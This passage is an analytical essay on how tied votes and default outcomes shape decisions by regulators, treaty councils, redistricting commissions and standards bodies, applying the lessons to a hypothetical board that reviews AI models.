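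Two of the six cases show how much the rule that a tie counts as a finding of injury can affect the outcome. In *Trent Tube Division Crucible Materials Corporation v. Avesta Sandvik Tube AB*, the commission had first voted 3–2 that Swedish pipes were not injuring American producers. By the time a court sent the decision back, one member from each side had left. The three who remained kept their views and a new member found injury, so the vote became 2–2 and the commission's finding changed to injury. In *Siemens Energy, Inc. v. US*, which concerned wind towers from China and Vietnam, only two of the six commissioners found that the industry was already injured. A third found only a threat of future injury, and three found neither. The law counts both kinds of yes vote together, so the vote was a 3–3 tie and therefore a finding of injury.

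*Judicial Review of ITC Material Injury Determinations* (Lyons, 2009) offers some evidence on the quality of tied decisions. Lyons, a lawyer at the commission, listed 226 court rulings on its decisions from 1980 to mid-2008. In 38% of them, judges sent the decision back, and they were almost twice as likely to do so after an even split as after a unanimous vote. This would make sense if commissioners tend to tie when the evidence is finely balanced or poorly explained. But there were so few ties that a handful of cases could produce the difference, and Lyons recorded the second Swedish vote as 3–2, not 2–2. Being sent back also does not mean that a decision was wrong. After courts returned the tied decisions on brass and industrial belts, the commission found injury again, by 4–2 and 5–1.

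### Opposite defaults for weapons inspections

The negotiators of two arms-control treaties chose opposite defaults for similar inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of a site at short notice. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. That takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The inspection therefore goes ahead after a 20–20 split, and even after a 30–9 vote to stop it.

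Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour from a council of 51 within 96 hours. A 25–25 split stops it, and so does a vote of 29–22 in favour. A member who abstains to avoid taking sides therefore makes an inspection less likely, whereas abstaining under the chemical weapons rule makes one more likely.

Under the test-ban treaty, the default changes once inspectors are at work. They must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and they continue unless at least 26 members vote to stop them. Starting an inspection requires broad support and ending one early requires a majority, so an evenly split council can do neither.

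The starting rules may differ partly because the evidence available before a vote differs. A worldwide network of sensors can detect nuclear explosions, so the test-ban council would often have independent data. Outsiders may have few clues about what a chemical plant is doing, and its operators can clean it quickly. Governments' reluctance to let foreigners near military nuclear sites probably mattered too.

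Neither rule has been used much. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first quarter-century, although governments publicly accused each other of violations. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the US and China, have not done so. The council that would vote on its inspections therefore does not exist yet.

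A default in favour of inspection has no effect until somebody requests an inspection. A government may hold back because it fears retaliation, or because a search that finds nothing would embarrass it. An AI inspection board could face the same problem if only rival developers or foreign governments could make requests. Letting the board's own staff start an inspection would help more than changing the number of votes needed to stop one.

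### Choosing a default by comparing losses

Suppose an evenly split board must either restrict an AI model or leave it alone. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the split. Let *M* be the loss from leaving a dangerous model alone, and *F* the loss from restricting a harmless one. Leaving the model alone has an expected loss of *pM*, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. Restriction is the better default when

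*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing a real danger is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, then *F* = 1 and *M* = 20, and the line is 1/21, or about 5%. If the two are equally bad, the line is 50%. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed danger, the line is 80%.

The formula assumes that restricting a dangerous model prevents all the harm. If it would prevent only half, perhaps because a similar model is available elsewhere, the decision affects only half of *M*. With the same figures, the line rises from 5% to about 9% (1/11).

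The same test applies to the trade commission's rule. If a 3–3 vote means that injury is about as likely as not, treating the tie as a yes makes sense only if leaving an injured industry unprotected does at least as much damage as charging an unnecessary duty. Presumably Ikenson would say it does less and the steelworkers' union would disagree, so they could agree about the evidence and still want opposite tie rules.

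### Why the numbers are hard to settle for AI

A 3–3 vote can leave the chance of danger far from 50%. Suppose again that six independent members are each right 70% of the time, about safe and dangerous models alike. Three votes on each side cancel out exactly, so *p* stays where it was before the vote. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, *p* is still 1%, which is below a 5% line, so the body should let the model through.

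Now suppose that each member raises the alarm over 60% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. A 3–3 split is then about nineteen times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and *p* rises from 1% to 16%. The same vote now justifies a restriction. If the board instead consists of two blocs that always vote against each other, a tie gives no information about whether the model is dangerous.

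To tell which case applies, a legislature would need to know how often dangerous models come before the board and how often board members make mistakes. A new AI regulator would have no long record of either, and its members would probably disagree about *p* for the same reasons they disagreed about the model.

*M* is even harder to estimate. For a faulty customer-service chatbot, it might be the cost of refunds. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it could be thousands or millions of deaths, and some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone. If *M* is a million times *F*, the line falls to about one in a million, and the formula leads to restriction almost regardless of the evidence. Someone who takes extinction seriously may accept that conclusion. Others will object that critics could imagine a catastrophe of that size for almost any model.

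*F* includes more than a developer's lost sales. A restricted model might have helped to find a drug or repair insecure software, and holding it back might let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anyone who expects that competitor to cause a disaster will count the disaster among the harms of restriction, so fear of a disaster can lead people to favor either default.

People who disagree about all three numbers can still agree on a default if their estimates put *p* on the same side of the line. Agreement is easier if legislators sort decisions by how easily someone can reverse them. A tie could block the public release of a model's files, because nobody can recall them once the public has downloaded them, but allow a limited trial on the company's own servers, where the company can shut the model off. It also helps to choose the rule before any particular model is under review, when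 few people know which developer it will favour.

### Members who prefer the default

The main objection to any default is that members who prefer it can trigger it by refusing to agree. A commissioner who wanted Verizon to get full relief would have done better to reject the FCC's partial grant than to vote for it. The court saw no evidence that anyone did this, but FEC Democrats used deadlocks deliberately when they stopped voting to close tied cases.

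This tactic matters most when members are negotiating over a text. Trade commissioners answer essentially a yes-or-no question, so three who believe imports are causing injury can vote that way and win. Holdouts have many more chances to object on a board that writes conditions for releasing an AI model. If a tie means release, the members who want the fewest conditions can reject every draft.

Reversing the default would give the same advantage to the other side. The WTO dispute over the trade commission's rule was partly about this. Indonesia argued that counting ties as yes was incompatible with a duty to take "special care" when injury is only threatened. The rule had not affected Indonesia's own case, in which all six commissioners had voted yes. Canada supported the challenge and said that the rule created a structural bias towards the companies asking for duties. If six commissioners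 voted by tossing coins, counting ties as yes would raise the chance of an injury finding from 34% to 66%. USTR answered that any way of breaking a tie puts the losing side at a similar disadvantage. The WTO panel rejected Indonesia's claims, as Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO panel sides fully with U.S. in dispute over duties* reported.

USTR was right that no tie rule is neutral, but Canada reasonably objected that, on the US view, Congress could also let one commissioner out of six impose duties. The need for some default doesn't justify a particular choice, but comparing the losses each default could cause can. Legislators can then make holding out less rewarding with deadlines, written reasons and expiry dates.

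A deadline stops a tie from keeping people waiting indefinitely, as happened to advertisers who asked the FEC about small online advertisements. But when silence means approval, holdouts know exactly how long they need to delay. A developer could help them by submitting its test results late. The law can prevent this by starting the clock only when the application is complete. It can also require a recorded vote before the default applies, so the public knows how each member voted.

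Requiring written reasons makes members defend the result they helped to produce, but it accomplishes little unless the law gives those reasons a role in court. FCC commissioners published individual statements about Verizon's petition, and the D.C. Circuit refused to treat them as the FCC's reasoning. The commissioners' statements about PJM mattered because Congress had told the courts to review the tie. Even then, a determined holdout with a good lawyer can usually write a rational justification, so the requirement exposes careless obstruction better than it prevents skilful obstruction.

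Expiry dates make a default temporary, but a second default then applies when time runs out. Under one telecommunications law, certain safeguards on long-distance telephone services ended after three years unless the FCC extended them. Officials who wanted the safeguards to end only had to wait, and when AT&T objected in 2004, the D.C. Circuit held that there was no FCC decision to review. Import duties come up for review after five years, but an even split on the trade commission counts in favour of keeping them.

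A legislature can use this to divide the advantage between the two sides. Suppose a tie delays an AI model for 60 days, after which the developer may release it unless a majority votes for a longer delay. The cautious members are guaranteed time for further tests, but they need a vote from the other side to get more. If the delay does a tenth as much harm as a permanent refusal, and the tests would catch half of the real dangers in time for the board to stop them, the line falls from about 5% to about 1%. The arrangement works only if somebody runs the tests and the results can change a member's mind. Otherwise the board will tie again on day 60, and the developer will release the model with nobody knowing more about its risks.

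## Odd numbers, chairs and outside tie-breakers

A default outcome determines what happens when members tie. Legislators can also try to make ties rarer, or name somebody to break them. The simplest precaution is an odd number of seats, but it works only while every seat is filled and every member votes. If each seat on a five-member board is empty 10% of the time, independently of the others, the board will have exactly four members about a third of the time (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 33%). An odd-numbered board can also deadlock when there are three options. If two members want to ban an AI model, two want to release it and one wants another trial, no option has the three votes needed for a majority.

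### Thirty-two months at two against two

The FCC has five seats, of which one party may hold three. Its Republican chair, Ajit Pai, left in January 2021 as Joe Biden took office, leaving two Democrats and two Republicans. Biden waited until October to nominate a fifth member, Gigi Sohn. Her nomination stalled in a Senate committee, and she withdrew in March 2023, as Axios' *Gigi Sohn withdraws FCC nomination* (2023) reported. The Senate confirmed another Democrat, Anna Gomez, that September. Engadget's *Anna Gomez confirmed as FCC commissioner, breaking a 32-month deadlock* reports that during the deadlock the commission acted against robocalls and banned equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but Democrats could not act on limits to customers' internet data or restore *net neutrality*, rules that stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The American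 Action Forum, a think tank, says the review of broadcast ownership rules also stalled.

The vacancy came at the most likely moment. Feinstein and Hemel (2018) point out in *Partisan Balance With Bite* that a cap on each party's seats means a new president inherits a commission on which the other party has only a bare majority. If one member of that majority leaves, the parties are level, but if a minority member leaves, the split is 3–1 and a party-line vote cannot tie.

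A November 2021 law also gave the FCC two years to write rules against digital discrimination, meaning unequal access to broadband by race, income or similar characteristics. The FCC adopted them on the law's second anniversary, seven weeks after Gomez arrived. The vote was 3–2, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Adopts Digital Discrimination Rules in 3-2 Vote* (2023), and the rules covered practices with unequal effects even if a company didn't intend them. If the Senate had taken two months longer to confirm Gomez, the FCC would probably have missed the deadline or adopted much weaker rules.

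Next TV's *FCC Chair Rosenworcel Tees Up Return of Net Neutrality Rule* reported that the chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, planned to announce the return of net neutrality one day after Gomez took office. That timing suggests the missing vote had been the main obstacle.

### Narrow majorities that undo each other

A fifth vote lets the commission act, but it also lets the next majority reverse the action. The FCC imposed net neutrality in 2015, repealed it in an order issued in 2018 and restored it in 2024, each time by 3–2 on party lines. The dispute was over whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" or an "information service". Providers of a telecommunications service must serve everyone on fair terms, much as telephone companies do, but the FCC cannot impose those duties on providers of an information service.

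The D.C. Circuit had upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 orders by deferring to the FCC's reading of the statute. After the Supreme Court ended such deference, the Sixth Circuit decided for itself in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that broadband is an information service, and set the restored rules aside. The judges wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". The vacancy may have affected this result, because a commission with a Democratic majority in 2021 could have passed the rules while courts still deferred. Even then, some judges doubted that an agency could settle so large a question without clearer instructions from Congress.

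A four-vote threshold would have blocked all three orders. Policy would have been stable, but with no net neutrality at any point, which is what the Republicans wanted. Reversals do more harm when people must invest more to comply. A company can switch off a disclaimer in an afternoon, but an AI developer that has to spend two years building a testing laboratory may reasonably wait to see who wins the next election. Legislators could let three of five members adopt a rule and require four to repeal it during its first few years, but that would protect bad rules as much as good ones.

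### What a chair already controls

A casting vote may add more to a chair's power than people tend to think, because many chairs already have more power than the other members. Phillips, in *Commission Chairs*, studied the statutes of 82 federal commissions and found that 49 had a *strong chair*, who directs the staff and usually decides what the members vote on. Among the 23 commissions that regulate private companies, 21 had one. These totals may be a little high, because they include twelve commissions, six of them regulators, whose statutes do not say who runs the staff. Phillips classified those twelve partly from personal knowledge of how several of them work. Even without them, 15 of the 23 regulators have a strong chair by statute.

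Members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early federal commission that Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, chose their own chair, and individual commissioners later supervised its bureaus. By 1949 a task force on government organisation was complaining that a bureau chief had to "report to five or more masters". It wanted chairs to handle administration while the full commission kept control of important matters. President Truman then transferred administrative powers to the chairs, most of whom the president selects. *The Chairman or the Board?* (Croston, 2014) quotes a senator from Truman's party who objected to "one-man agencies".

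*The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions* (Phillips, 2024) argues that the larger change came later, when agencies began making policy through general rules instead of decisions in individual cases. A commissioner with two assistants can write an opinion in a case, but a major rule needs economists, lawyers and often hundreds of pages of justification to survive in court. Ordinary commissioners have at most five staff of their own, and sometimes none, so they mostly bargain over a text that the chair's staff has written.

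Even a clear majority can struggle to act when the chair opposes it. In December 2021, three Democrats on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, voted to ask the public for comments on bank mergers. The Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, opposed them, and the agency's general counsel refused to publish the request. According to Phillips in *Rulemakings at Multimember Agencies*, the Democrats had a document to vote on partly because one of them ran another agency and could use its staff. McWilliams resigned within weeks. The Justice Department later advised that a chair may not stop the FDIC's majority from voting, but it did not say how the majority could force a vote.

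A casting vote would add to the chair's powers. If six members each vote by coin toss and the chair breaks ties, the chair is on the winning side 81% of the time and each of the others 63%. If the members form two equal blocs that always vote together, the chair's bloc wins every contested vote. A president who picks the chair would then control a board that looks evenly balanced. The FEC's chair changes party every year, so a casting vote there could make enforcement policy switch back and forth each year.

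A rule can restrict how the chair uses a tie-breaking vote. By convention, the Speaker of the British House of Commons votes to allow further debate where that is possible and otherwise to leave things as they are. When members tied 310–310 over Brexit business in April 2019, Speaker John Bercow voted no under this convention. A chair who follows such a rule has almost no personal power, but is then in effect only announcing a default outcome.

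Phillips would let commissioners elect their chair and replace one who ignored the majority. That would have helped at the FDIC, but on an evenly split board, the vote for chair could also tie.

### Whether party limits change who is appointed

Both the danger of ties and the value of a fifth member depend on whether members from different parties disagree. Critics long suspected that presidents met party limits by appointing sympathetic people with the other party's label, and a Senate committee's staff report made this complaint in 1976. Feinstein and Hemel tested the claim using 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, estimating their political views from campaign donations. The scale runs from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative.

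Under Jimmy Carter, appointees from the president's own party and those from the other party were 0.795 points apart on average. The gap grew under every later president and reached 1.917 under Barack Obama. Since about 2000, Democrats appointed by Republican presidents have had almost the same scores as Democrats appointed by Democratic presidents, and the same is true of Republicans. The trend continued into Donald Trump's first term. Feinstein and Hemel's *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)* gives the example of a Democrat he nominated to the energy regulator in 2017, who was then working for Democratic senators.

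Feinstein and Hemel considered two explanations. One is that the Senate might insist on genuine members of the other party, but then the gap should widen when the president's opponents control the Senate, and they found no such pattern. The more probable explanation is that presidents have run out of liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats to choose from. Donations are an imperfect measure, since an ambitious lawyer may give money to look loyal, and only 80% of appointees could be matched to donors. But either problem seems unlikely to produce such a steady increase.

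Party limits therefore put real opponents on a commission, though the study did not test whether those opponents improve its decisions. Its findings imply that an empty fifth seat is more likely to cause deadlock now than in 1980, when a moderate on either side might have voted with the other party.

### A five-member election commission

The best-known plan to end ties at the FEC was part of the For the People Act, a broad election bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2019 and 2021 with no Republican votes but never passed the Senate. The bill would have cut the commission from six seats to five and let no party hold more than two, so at least one member would have had to be an independent or come from a smaller party. Anyone who had worked for, donated to or registered with a party in the previous five years would have counted as belonging to it. An advisory panel would have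 suggested candidates for the commission, and the president would have appointed the chair, who would have run the staff.

Republicans argued that this would give the president's party control of enforcement. A president could appoint two allies and an independent who agreed with them, and the three could then investigate the president's opponents. Supporters answered that the five-year rule and Senate confirmation would keep out partisans posing as independents, and that an independent would break the ties that had stopped many investigations.

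The Republican charge is the stronger argument. Feinstein and Hemel left the few independent appointees out of their analysis, so their results offer no reassurance about independents. The results even suggest a reason to worry, because party labels now reveal a good deal about a nominee's views and an independent has no label. Someone who has made no donations for five years has been discreet but may not be neutral. Phillips's findings add to the concern, since the president would choose the person who directs investigators. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably also dismiss an independent for an unwelcome vote.

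The plan would still have ended most of the FEC's deadlocks. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how one weighs violations that go uninvestigated now against partisan investigations that might happen later. Letting the president choose the tie-breaker makes the risk of partisan investigations about as high as it can be, so reformers who want a fifth vote need another way to fill the seat.

### Lots and final offers

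Nobody can lobby a random tie-breaker such as a coin toss. In January 2018, Virginia officials settled a tied legislative election by drawing a name from a bowl, which gave Republicans a 51–49 majority in the chamber. Random choice suited that case because the candidates had equal claims, but it is a poor way to make a safety decision. Whatever the chance of danger, the expected loss from a coin toss is halfway between the expected losses from the two possible defaults, so a toss can never beat the better default. The prospect of a toss could still help indirectly, because members who dislike gambling may prefer to compromise.

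In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits a complete proposal, and an outsider must choose one without changing it. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to make a moderate one. American baseball teams and players have settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s.

The two sides make more moderate offers when they can better predict the outsider's view. Suppose two blocs disagree about how many days of testing to require before release, and the outsider will pick the offer closer to a private view of the right number. If that view is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 90 days, the blocs' best offers are 30 and 90. Lowering the cautious bloc's offer from 90 to 70 would raise its chance of winning from a half to two-thirds, but the expected result would fall from 60 days to about 57. If both blocs know that the outsider's view lies between 55 and 65,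 their best offers are 55 and 65. An outsider with a published record therefore brings the sides closer together than an unknown one. The method also needs something to adjust, such as the length of a trial, because a choice between only release and refusal leaves no room for a moderate offer.

### Three states and their maps

American states redraw their electoral districts after each ten-year census. Legislators tend to favour their own party when they do it, so some states give the job to commissions. In 2021, the commissions in New Jersey, Virginia and Michigan each had a different way of handling disagreement.

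New Jersey's commission for congressional districts has six members from each party and a thirteenth whom they are supposed to choose together. If they cannot agree, the state's Supreme Court picks between the two candidates with the most votes. As in final-offer arbitration, each party does better by proposing someone the judges will find acceptable. The court chose John Wallace, a former justice whom the Democrats had proposed. Each party then drew a map. Wallace found both acceptable and voted for the Democrats' map, explaining that the Republicans' had won ten years earlier. The Republicans sued, and the court asked him for fuller reasons. Wallace then wrote that the Democratic map was fairer between the parties, and the court dismissed the case, leaving the map in place.

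A tie-breaker can also bring the two sides closer together. New Jersey has a separate commission to draw its state legislative districts, and in 2021 the chief justice appointed a retired judge as its neutral member. The commission approved a compromise map by 9–2.

Virginia's new redistricting commission had eight members from each party, half of them legislators and half citizens, and no tie-breaker. A map needed the votes of six of the eight legislators and six of the eight citizens. The commission hired separate lawyers and map-drawers for the two parties, and members could not agree on whose drafts to start from. In October, three Democratic citizens walked out, leaving it without a quorum, and it never produced a map. The state's Supreme Court appointed one expert from each party's list, and the two worked together on maps that the court adopted unanimously. The parties' nominees were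 evidently able to agree when there were only two of them, both experts working for a court.

Michigan chose its thirteen redistricting commissioners by lot from thousands of applicants: four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who supported neither party. A map needed seven votes, including at least two from each of the three groups. If no map qualified, each commissioner could submit one and all would rank them. The map with the most points would win, provided that at least two commissioners from outside its author's group had ranked it in their top half. If no map met that test, or the leaders tied, the secretary of state would choose at random. The commissioners never needed this procedure. They passed the congressional map 8–5, with the minimum two Democrats and two Republicans in favour, and the two legislative maps by wider margins. The prospect of a random choice may have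 encouraged them to agree, but the absence of politicians may have too. Two years later, federal judges struck down thirteen of the legislative districts around Detroit because the commission had relied too heavily on race, even though the maps had support from all three groups.

It is easier to force a decision on electoral maps than on AI safety. A state must have new districts before the next election, whereas an AI regulator can postpone a decision for years. The parties' interests in a map are also nearly symmetrical, and taking turns is at least a fair way to divide them. Taking turns deciding whether a model is dangerous would make no sense, because the danger does not depend on who won last time. The three states provide only thin evidence of how rules affect bargaining, because each had one round and the members were very different. They provide no evidence of which rule leads to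 correct judgments about technical risks.

### Who appoints the tie-breaker, and when

If the body appoints a tie-breaker after a dispute begins, everyone involved can judge which candidate will help them. The two blocs will then probably split evenly on whom to choose, and whoever settles that tie decides the case. Finding a tie-breaker also takes time, and the person chosen must still read the evidence.

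An appointment made in advance avoids this, because nobody yet knows which cases will come up. But a permanent tie-breaker on a board of two disciplined blocs decides every contested vote, so the blocs have little reason to bargain with each other and companies know whom to lobby. New Jersey limits both problems by appointing its extra member for one task only, after the parties have formed but before they present their final maps.

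A board that hears many cases could agree on a list of, say, seven qualified outsiders at the start of each year. If the board tied, each bloc would strike two names, and the tie-breaker would be drawn by lot from the remaining three. Each bloc could remove the people it trusted least, and nobody could be sure whom to lobby beforehand. The outsider would also have to give reasons based on the evidence, which would rule out Wallace's first explanation. The list may be hard to fill, because it needs people who understand advanced AI and have no ties to the developers.

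An American federal regulator has fewer options for who appoints a tie-breaker. Croston explains that the Constitution allows Congress to let courts or heads of departments appoint "inferior Officers", but requires the president to nominate more senior ones for the Senate to confirm. Someone whose vote could decide what a whole commission does would probably count as senior, so Congress might be unable to copy New Jersey's court-appointed member. It could instead have the president and the Senate approve a whole list of tie-breakers in advance, with one drawn by lot for each case. The president would still shape the list, but could not pick who decides a particular case.

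## Consensus rules in standards bodies

Most standards bodies keep revising a text until serious opposition to it ends, and they seldom appoint a tie-breaker. A *technical standard* is an agreed specification, such as the size of a shipping container or the format of an email address. Most standards are voluntary. Private organisations write them through committees of experts, a practice that Yates and Murphy trace to late-nineteenth-century engineering societies.

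The European Union's AI Act relies on consensus decision-making. The Act sets broad requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the details to a standards committee.

### From draft to publication

A European AI standard starts in a working group, whose experts argue over a draft until they agree on it. In the *public enquiry* that follows, national standards bodies consult on the draft in their own countries, send in comments and vote. The experts normally revise the text in response, and the national bodies hold a *formal vote* on the final version before publication.

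According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission, the EU's executive, also checks whether each published standard written to support the AI Act accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission can list the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that companies following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. A company may comply in another way, but it has to make its own case that it has done so.

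National bodies vote on a draft at two points on this route, but it can spend years in the working group before the first vote. How long it stays there depends a good deal on what the group means by consensus.

### Three meanings of consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Somebody has to judge whether opposition is sustained, whether the issue is substantial and whether the objectors are an important part of those concerned. An entire industry would count as an important part, but one stubborn expert probably wouldn't. ISO also puts the draft to a ballot, in which at least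 two-thirds of the participating national members that vote must approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose committees wrote the Wi-Fi standards, relies more on counting votes. Its wireless groups require 75% of the yes and no votes for a technical decision and ignore abstentions. Any bloc with more than a quarter of those votes can therefore block a decision, though no single member can. If 165 people vote, 42 can stop a proposal that the other 123 support.

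The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on, tries not to decide by counting votes. It has participants instead of members, so nobody could say who is entitled to vote. Its engineers work by *rough consensus*, which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains. The chair of a working group asks whether the group has properly considered each technical objection. If the group has answered an objection, or has good reason to accept the flaw, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees.

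Resnick gives two deliberately extreme examples. In one, a hundred people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. Nobody answers the warning, so there is no consensus. In the other, a handful of experts have explained why they prefer a well-tested algorithm to a colleague's more elegant one. The colleague recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets none, so the chair can still find rough consensus for the well-tested algorithm.

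Asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" brings out serious problems, whereas asking "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites people to state a preference. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly where support lies without producing a number that looks like a result. When the room is evenly split, a group may toss a coin, but only to decide which proposal to discuss first. Resnick also warns against false agreement, where people give up because they are tired of arguing, or two factions each drop a valid objection in exchange for the other's silence.

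This gives the chair more discretion than a casting vote would, because it applies even when the chair sides with a small minority. The chair has to give reasons, and anyone can appeal. Resnick admits that the second example would be "incredibly difficult" for an appeals body to sort out, and that in practice many IETF decisions had come to look like votes. Rough consensus also works best for objections that engineers can answer by testing, such as whether a protocol congests a network. If half of an AI safety board thinks a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster is acceptable and the other half does not, no experiment will answer the objection, so a chair who declares it answered is choosing a side.

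### Commercial interests and delay

The IETF took longer to produce standards as the internet became more commercial. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied its output from 1993 to 2003 and linked the slowdown to *distributional conflict*, meaning disputes over who gains and who loses from a standard. Simcoe analyzed the IETF's drafts and email discussions, and used email addresses to estimate roughly how many participants in each working group came from companies.

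Commercial groups might have been slower because they took on harder problems, so Simcoe compared the IETF's proposed standards with its informational documents, which nobody has to follow. The same engineers write both kinds, on similar technology, but companies have much less reason to fight over the informational ones. Greater commercial participation went with longer delays for proposed standards but not for informational documents, whereas technical difficulty should have delayed both.

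The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive. A group may take more care over a standard because people will build products on it, and that care could matter more when many companies plan to do so. Because the study measured speed, it also cannot show whether the slower standards were better.

### When to stop waiting

Waiting can improve a decision if the side with the better proposal is willing to hold out longer. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe model a committee dispute as a war of attrition, in which two sponsors each wait for the other to give way. They compare this with immediately choosing a proposal at random and with letting a neutral party who knows nothing about the proposals break the deadlock.

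A simplified version shows how the three compare. Two companies each propose a standard. The quality of each proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each company knows only the quality of its own. Everyone's benefit is proportional to the quality of the standard they adopt, and that benefit shrinks at a steady rate while they wait. The winning company earns *w* times as much from the standard as the loser, so *w* measures how much each has at stake in winning.

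Each company holds out until the chance that its rival is about to give way no longer justifies the cost of waiting. A company with a better proposal gains more by winning, so it waits longer, and the better proposal always wins. But if the weaker proposal has quality *m*, its sponsor gives way only when delay has reduced the benefit to (1 − *m*²)^(*w* − 1) of its original size. Averaged over all pairs of proposals, the expected benefit is

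∫₀¹ (1 − *m*²)^*w* d*m*.

This comes to 8/15, or 0.53, when the winner earns twice as much as the loser, and 16/35, or 0.46, when it earns three times as much. An immediate coin toss gives 0.50 in both cases.

| How the committee decides | Winner earns twice as much | Winner earns three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wait until one side gives way | 0.53 | 0.46 |
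| Wait until a set date, then toss a coin | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Adopt the better proposal at once (an unattainable ideal) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the third row, a neutral party announces a date in advance and tosses a coin on that date if neither proposal has been withdrawn. In the first column, that date comes when delay has used up 11% of the benefit. Companies with proposals of quality below one-third withdraw before then, because they would earn more from a typical surviving rival's standard than from winning with their own. The toss keeps further delay from using up too much of the benefit.

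Farrell and Simcoe also find that reducing each side's stake in winning shortens delays and can encourage companies to improve their proposals beforehand. A standards body could reduce the stakes by requiring companies to license their patents for free. In the table, lowering the winner's advantage from three times to two raises the value of waiting from 0.46 to 0.53.

The model assumes that the sides cannot merge their proposals or pay each other to give way, and that they learn nothing new while they wait. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, where a few months of testing can change what everyone believes about a system. It is more realistic when both sides have already presented their evidence.

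### A radio standard that nobody could pass

Ultra-wideband radio sends data over short distances by spreading a weak signal across a very wide range of frequencies. An IEEE task group formed in January 2003 to choose a standard for it, and the candidates soon narrowed to two designs. eWeek reported that an alliance led by Intel backed MB-OFDM, while the chip maker Freescale promoted what became known as DS-UWB.

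In November 2003, the MB-OFDM design won a first vote by 89 to 65. It then needed 75% in a confirmation vote but got 58%, or 96 votes to 69, according to *Albuquerque Meeting Minutes* (Miller, 2003). Opponents said the design might break the US communications regulator's rules, which seemed to require measuring its signal while it was not hopping between frequencies. They also worried about interference with other radios and about patent fees. Several promised to reconsider if the regulator confirmed in writing that the design was legal.

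The regulator granted a waiver in March 2005 that removed the measurement problem, but when the group voted again on 16 November, support fell to 53% (56 to 49). Rasor (2005), in *Vancouver Meeting Minutes*, noted that nobody had submitted written technical objections before that vote, although the chairs had formally requested them only two days earlier. Fewer people voted than in 2003, and the waiver did not settle the patent question. Even so, the result suggests that many no votes depended less on the legal objection than on which company's design would win.

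The next day a Motorola engineer proposed a compromise that would give each design its own part of the spectrum. It failed 27–34. On 17 January 2006 the task group voted 71–4, with ten abstentions, to recommend closing the project (McInnis, 2006, *Waikoloa TG3a Interim Meeting Minutes*). The minutes of its parent group record a vote of 72–0 in favour, with three abstentions (IEEE, 2006). For years neither design had been able to reach 75%, but the members easily passed that mark when they voted to close the project.

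Heile (2006), the parent group's chair, explained the outcome in an email titled *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*. One alliance had been willing to accept a joint proposal, but the other had refused and had enough votes to block progress. Heile had already told colleagues that the 75% rule made blocking "relatively easy" and that such collisions were becoming more common. Sherman (2006) replied with a list of possible reforms in *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*. The IEEE could lower the threshold to 66%, give each organisation a single vote, limit who could vote in a task group, or split a project automatically once it met a definition of stalemate.

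A 66% threshold would not have saved this project, because MB-OFDM never got more than 58% of the vote. MB-OFDM would have won both times under a simple majority rule, but Freescale could still have sold its own design. Giving each company one vote might have reduced the advantage of sending many employees to a meeting, but it would not have made either alliance give up. Automatically splitting the project would at least have produced two written specifications.

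The group may not have lost much. Heile thought it was probably too early to write a standard, because regulators around the world had not settled their rules and nobody knew what customers wanted. Neither design became a common consumer technology.

### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had a harder problem when its Tracking Protection Working Group tried to standardise a browser setting called *Do Not Track*. The setting would tell websites that a user did not want companies to follow them from site to site. Privacy groups and advertisers took part but disagreed about what a website should do when it received the signal.

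In July 2013 the chairs of the W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group had to choose a starting text for the Do Not Track compliance rules. The W3C's *Explanatory memorandum* records that they preferred a draft from June to a proposal by the Digital Advertising Alliance and other members. That autumn the alliance announced that it would leave the group. The chairs had a procedure for settling the argument, but they could not make advertisers obey a voluntary signal.

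The group then polled its members from 18 September to 9 October on whether to continue. Members could support more than one option. Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* reported that 43 people answered and 66 did not. Pfeifle published the results for an association of privacy professionals.

| Option | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the existing plan | 16 | 26 |
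| Define the signal first, then the rules for obeying it | 21 | 15 |
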